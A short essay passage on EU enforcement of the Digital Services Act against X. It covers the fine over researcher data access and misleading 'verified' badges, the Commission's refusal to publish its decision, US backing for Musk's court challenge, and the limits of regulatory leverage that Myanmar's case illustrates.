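The Commission has been less open than it asks companies to be. It fined X partly for restricting researchers' access to public data and for selling "verified" badges that misled users. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports from the decision that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each badge application. But Fabbri could read the decision only because a US House committee had released it. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, says the Commission refused to publish it partly because companies might then cooperate less. He thinks publication would have helped rebut the charge that the EU was censoring speech.

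That charge has become a diplomatic problem. The US government is joining Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the X fine in court, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. A platform is easier to regulate than a rival's arsenal, but a powerful government may still defend it.

Europe can also bargain with platforms because it has hundreds of millions of well-off customers. Myanmar had no such leverage, and its army was using Facebook for its own purposes. The DSA lets the Commission order emergency measures only in a crisis that threatens people in the EU.
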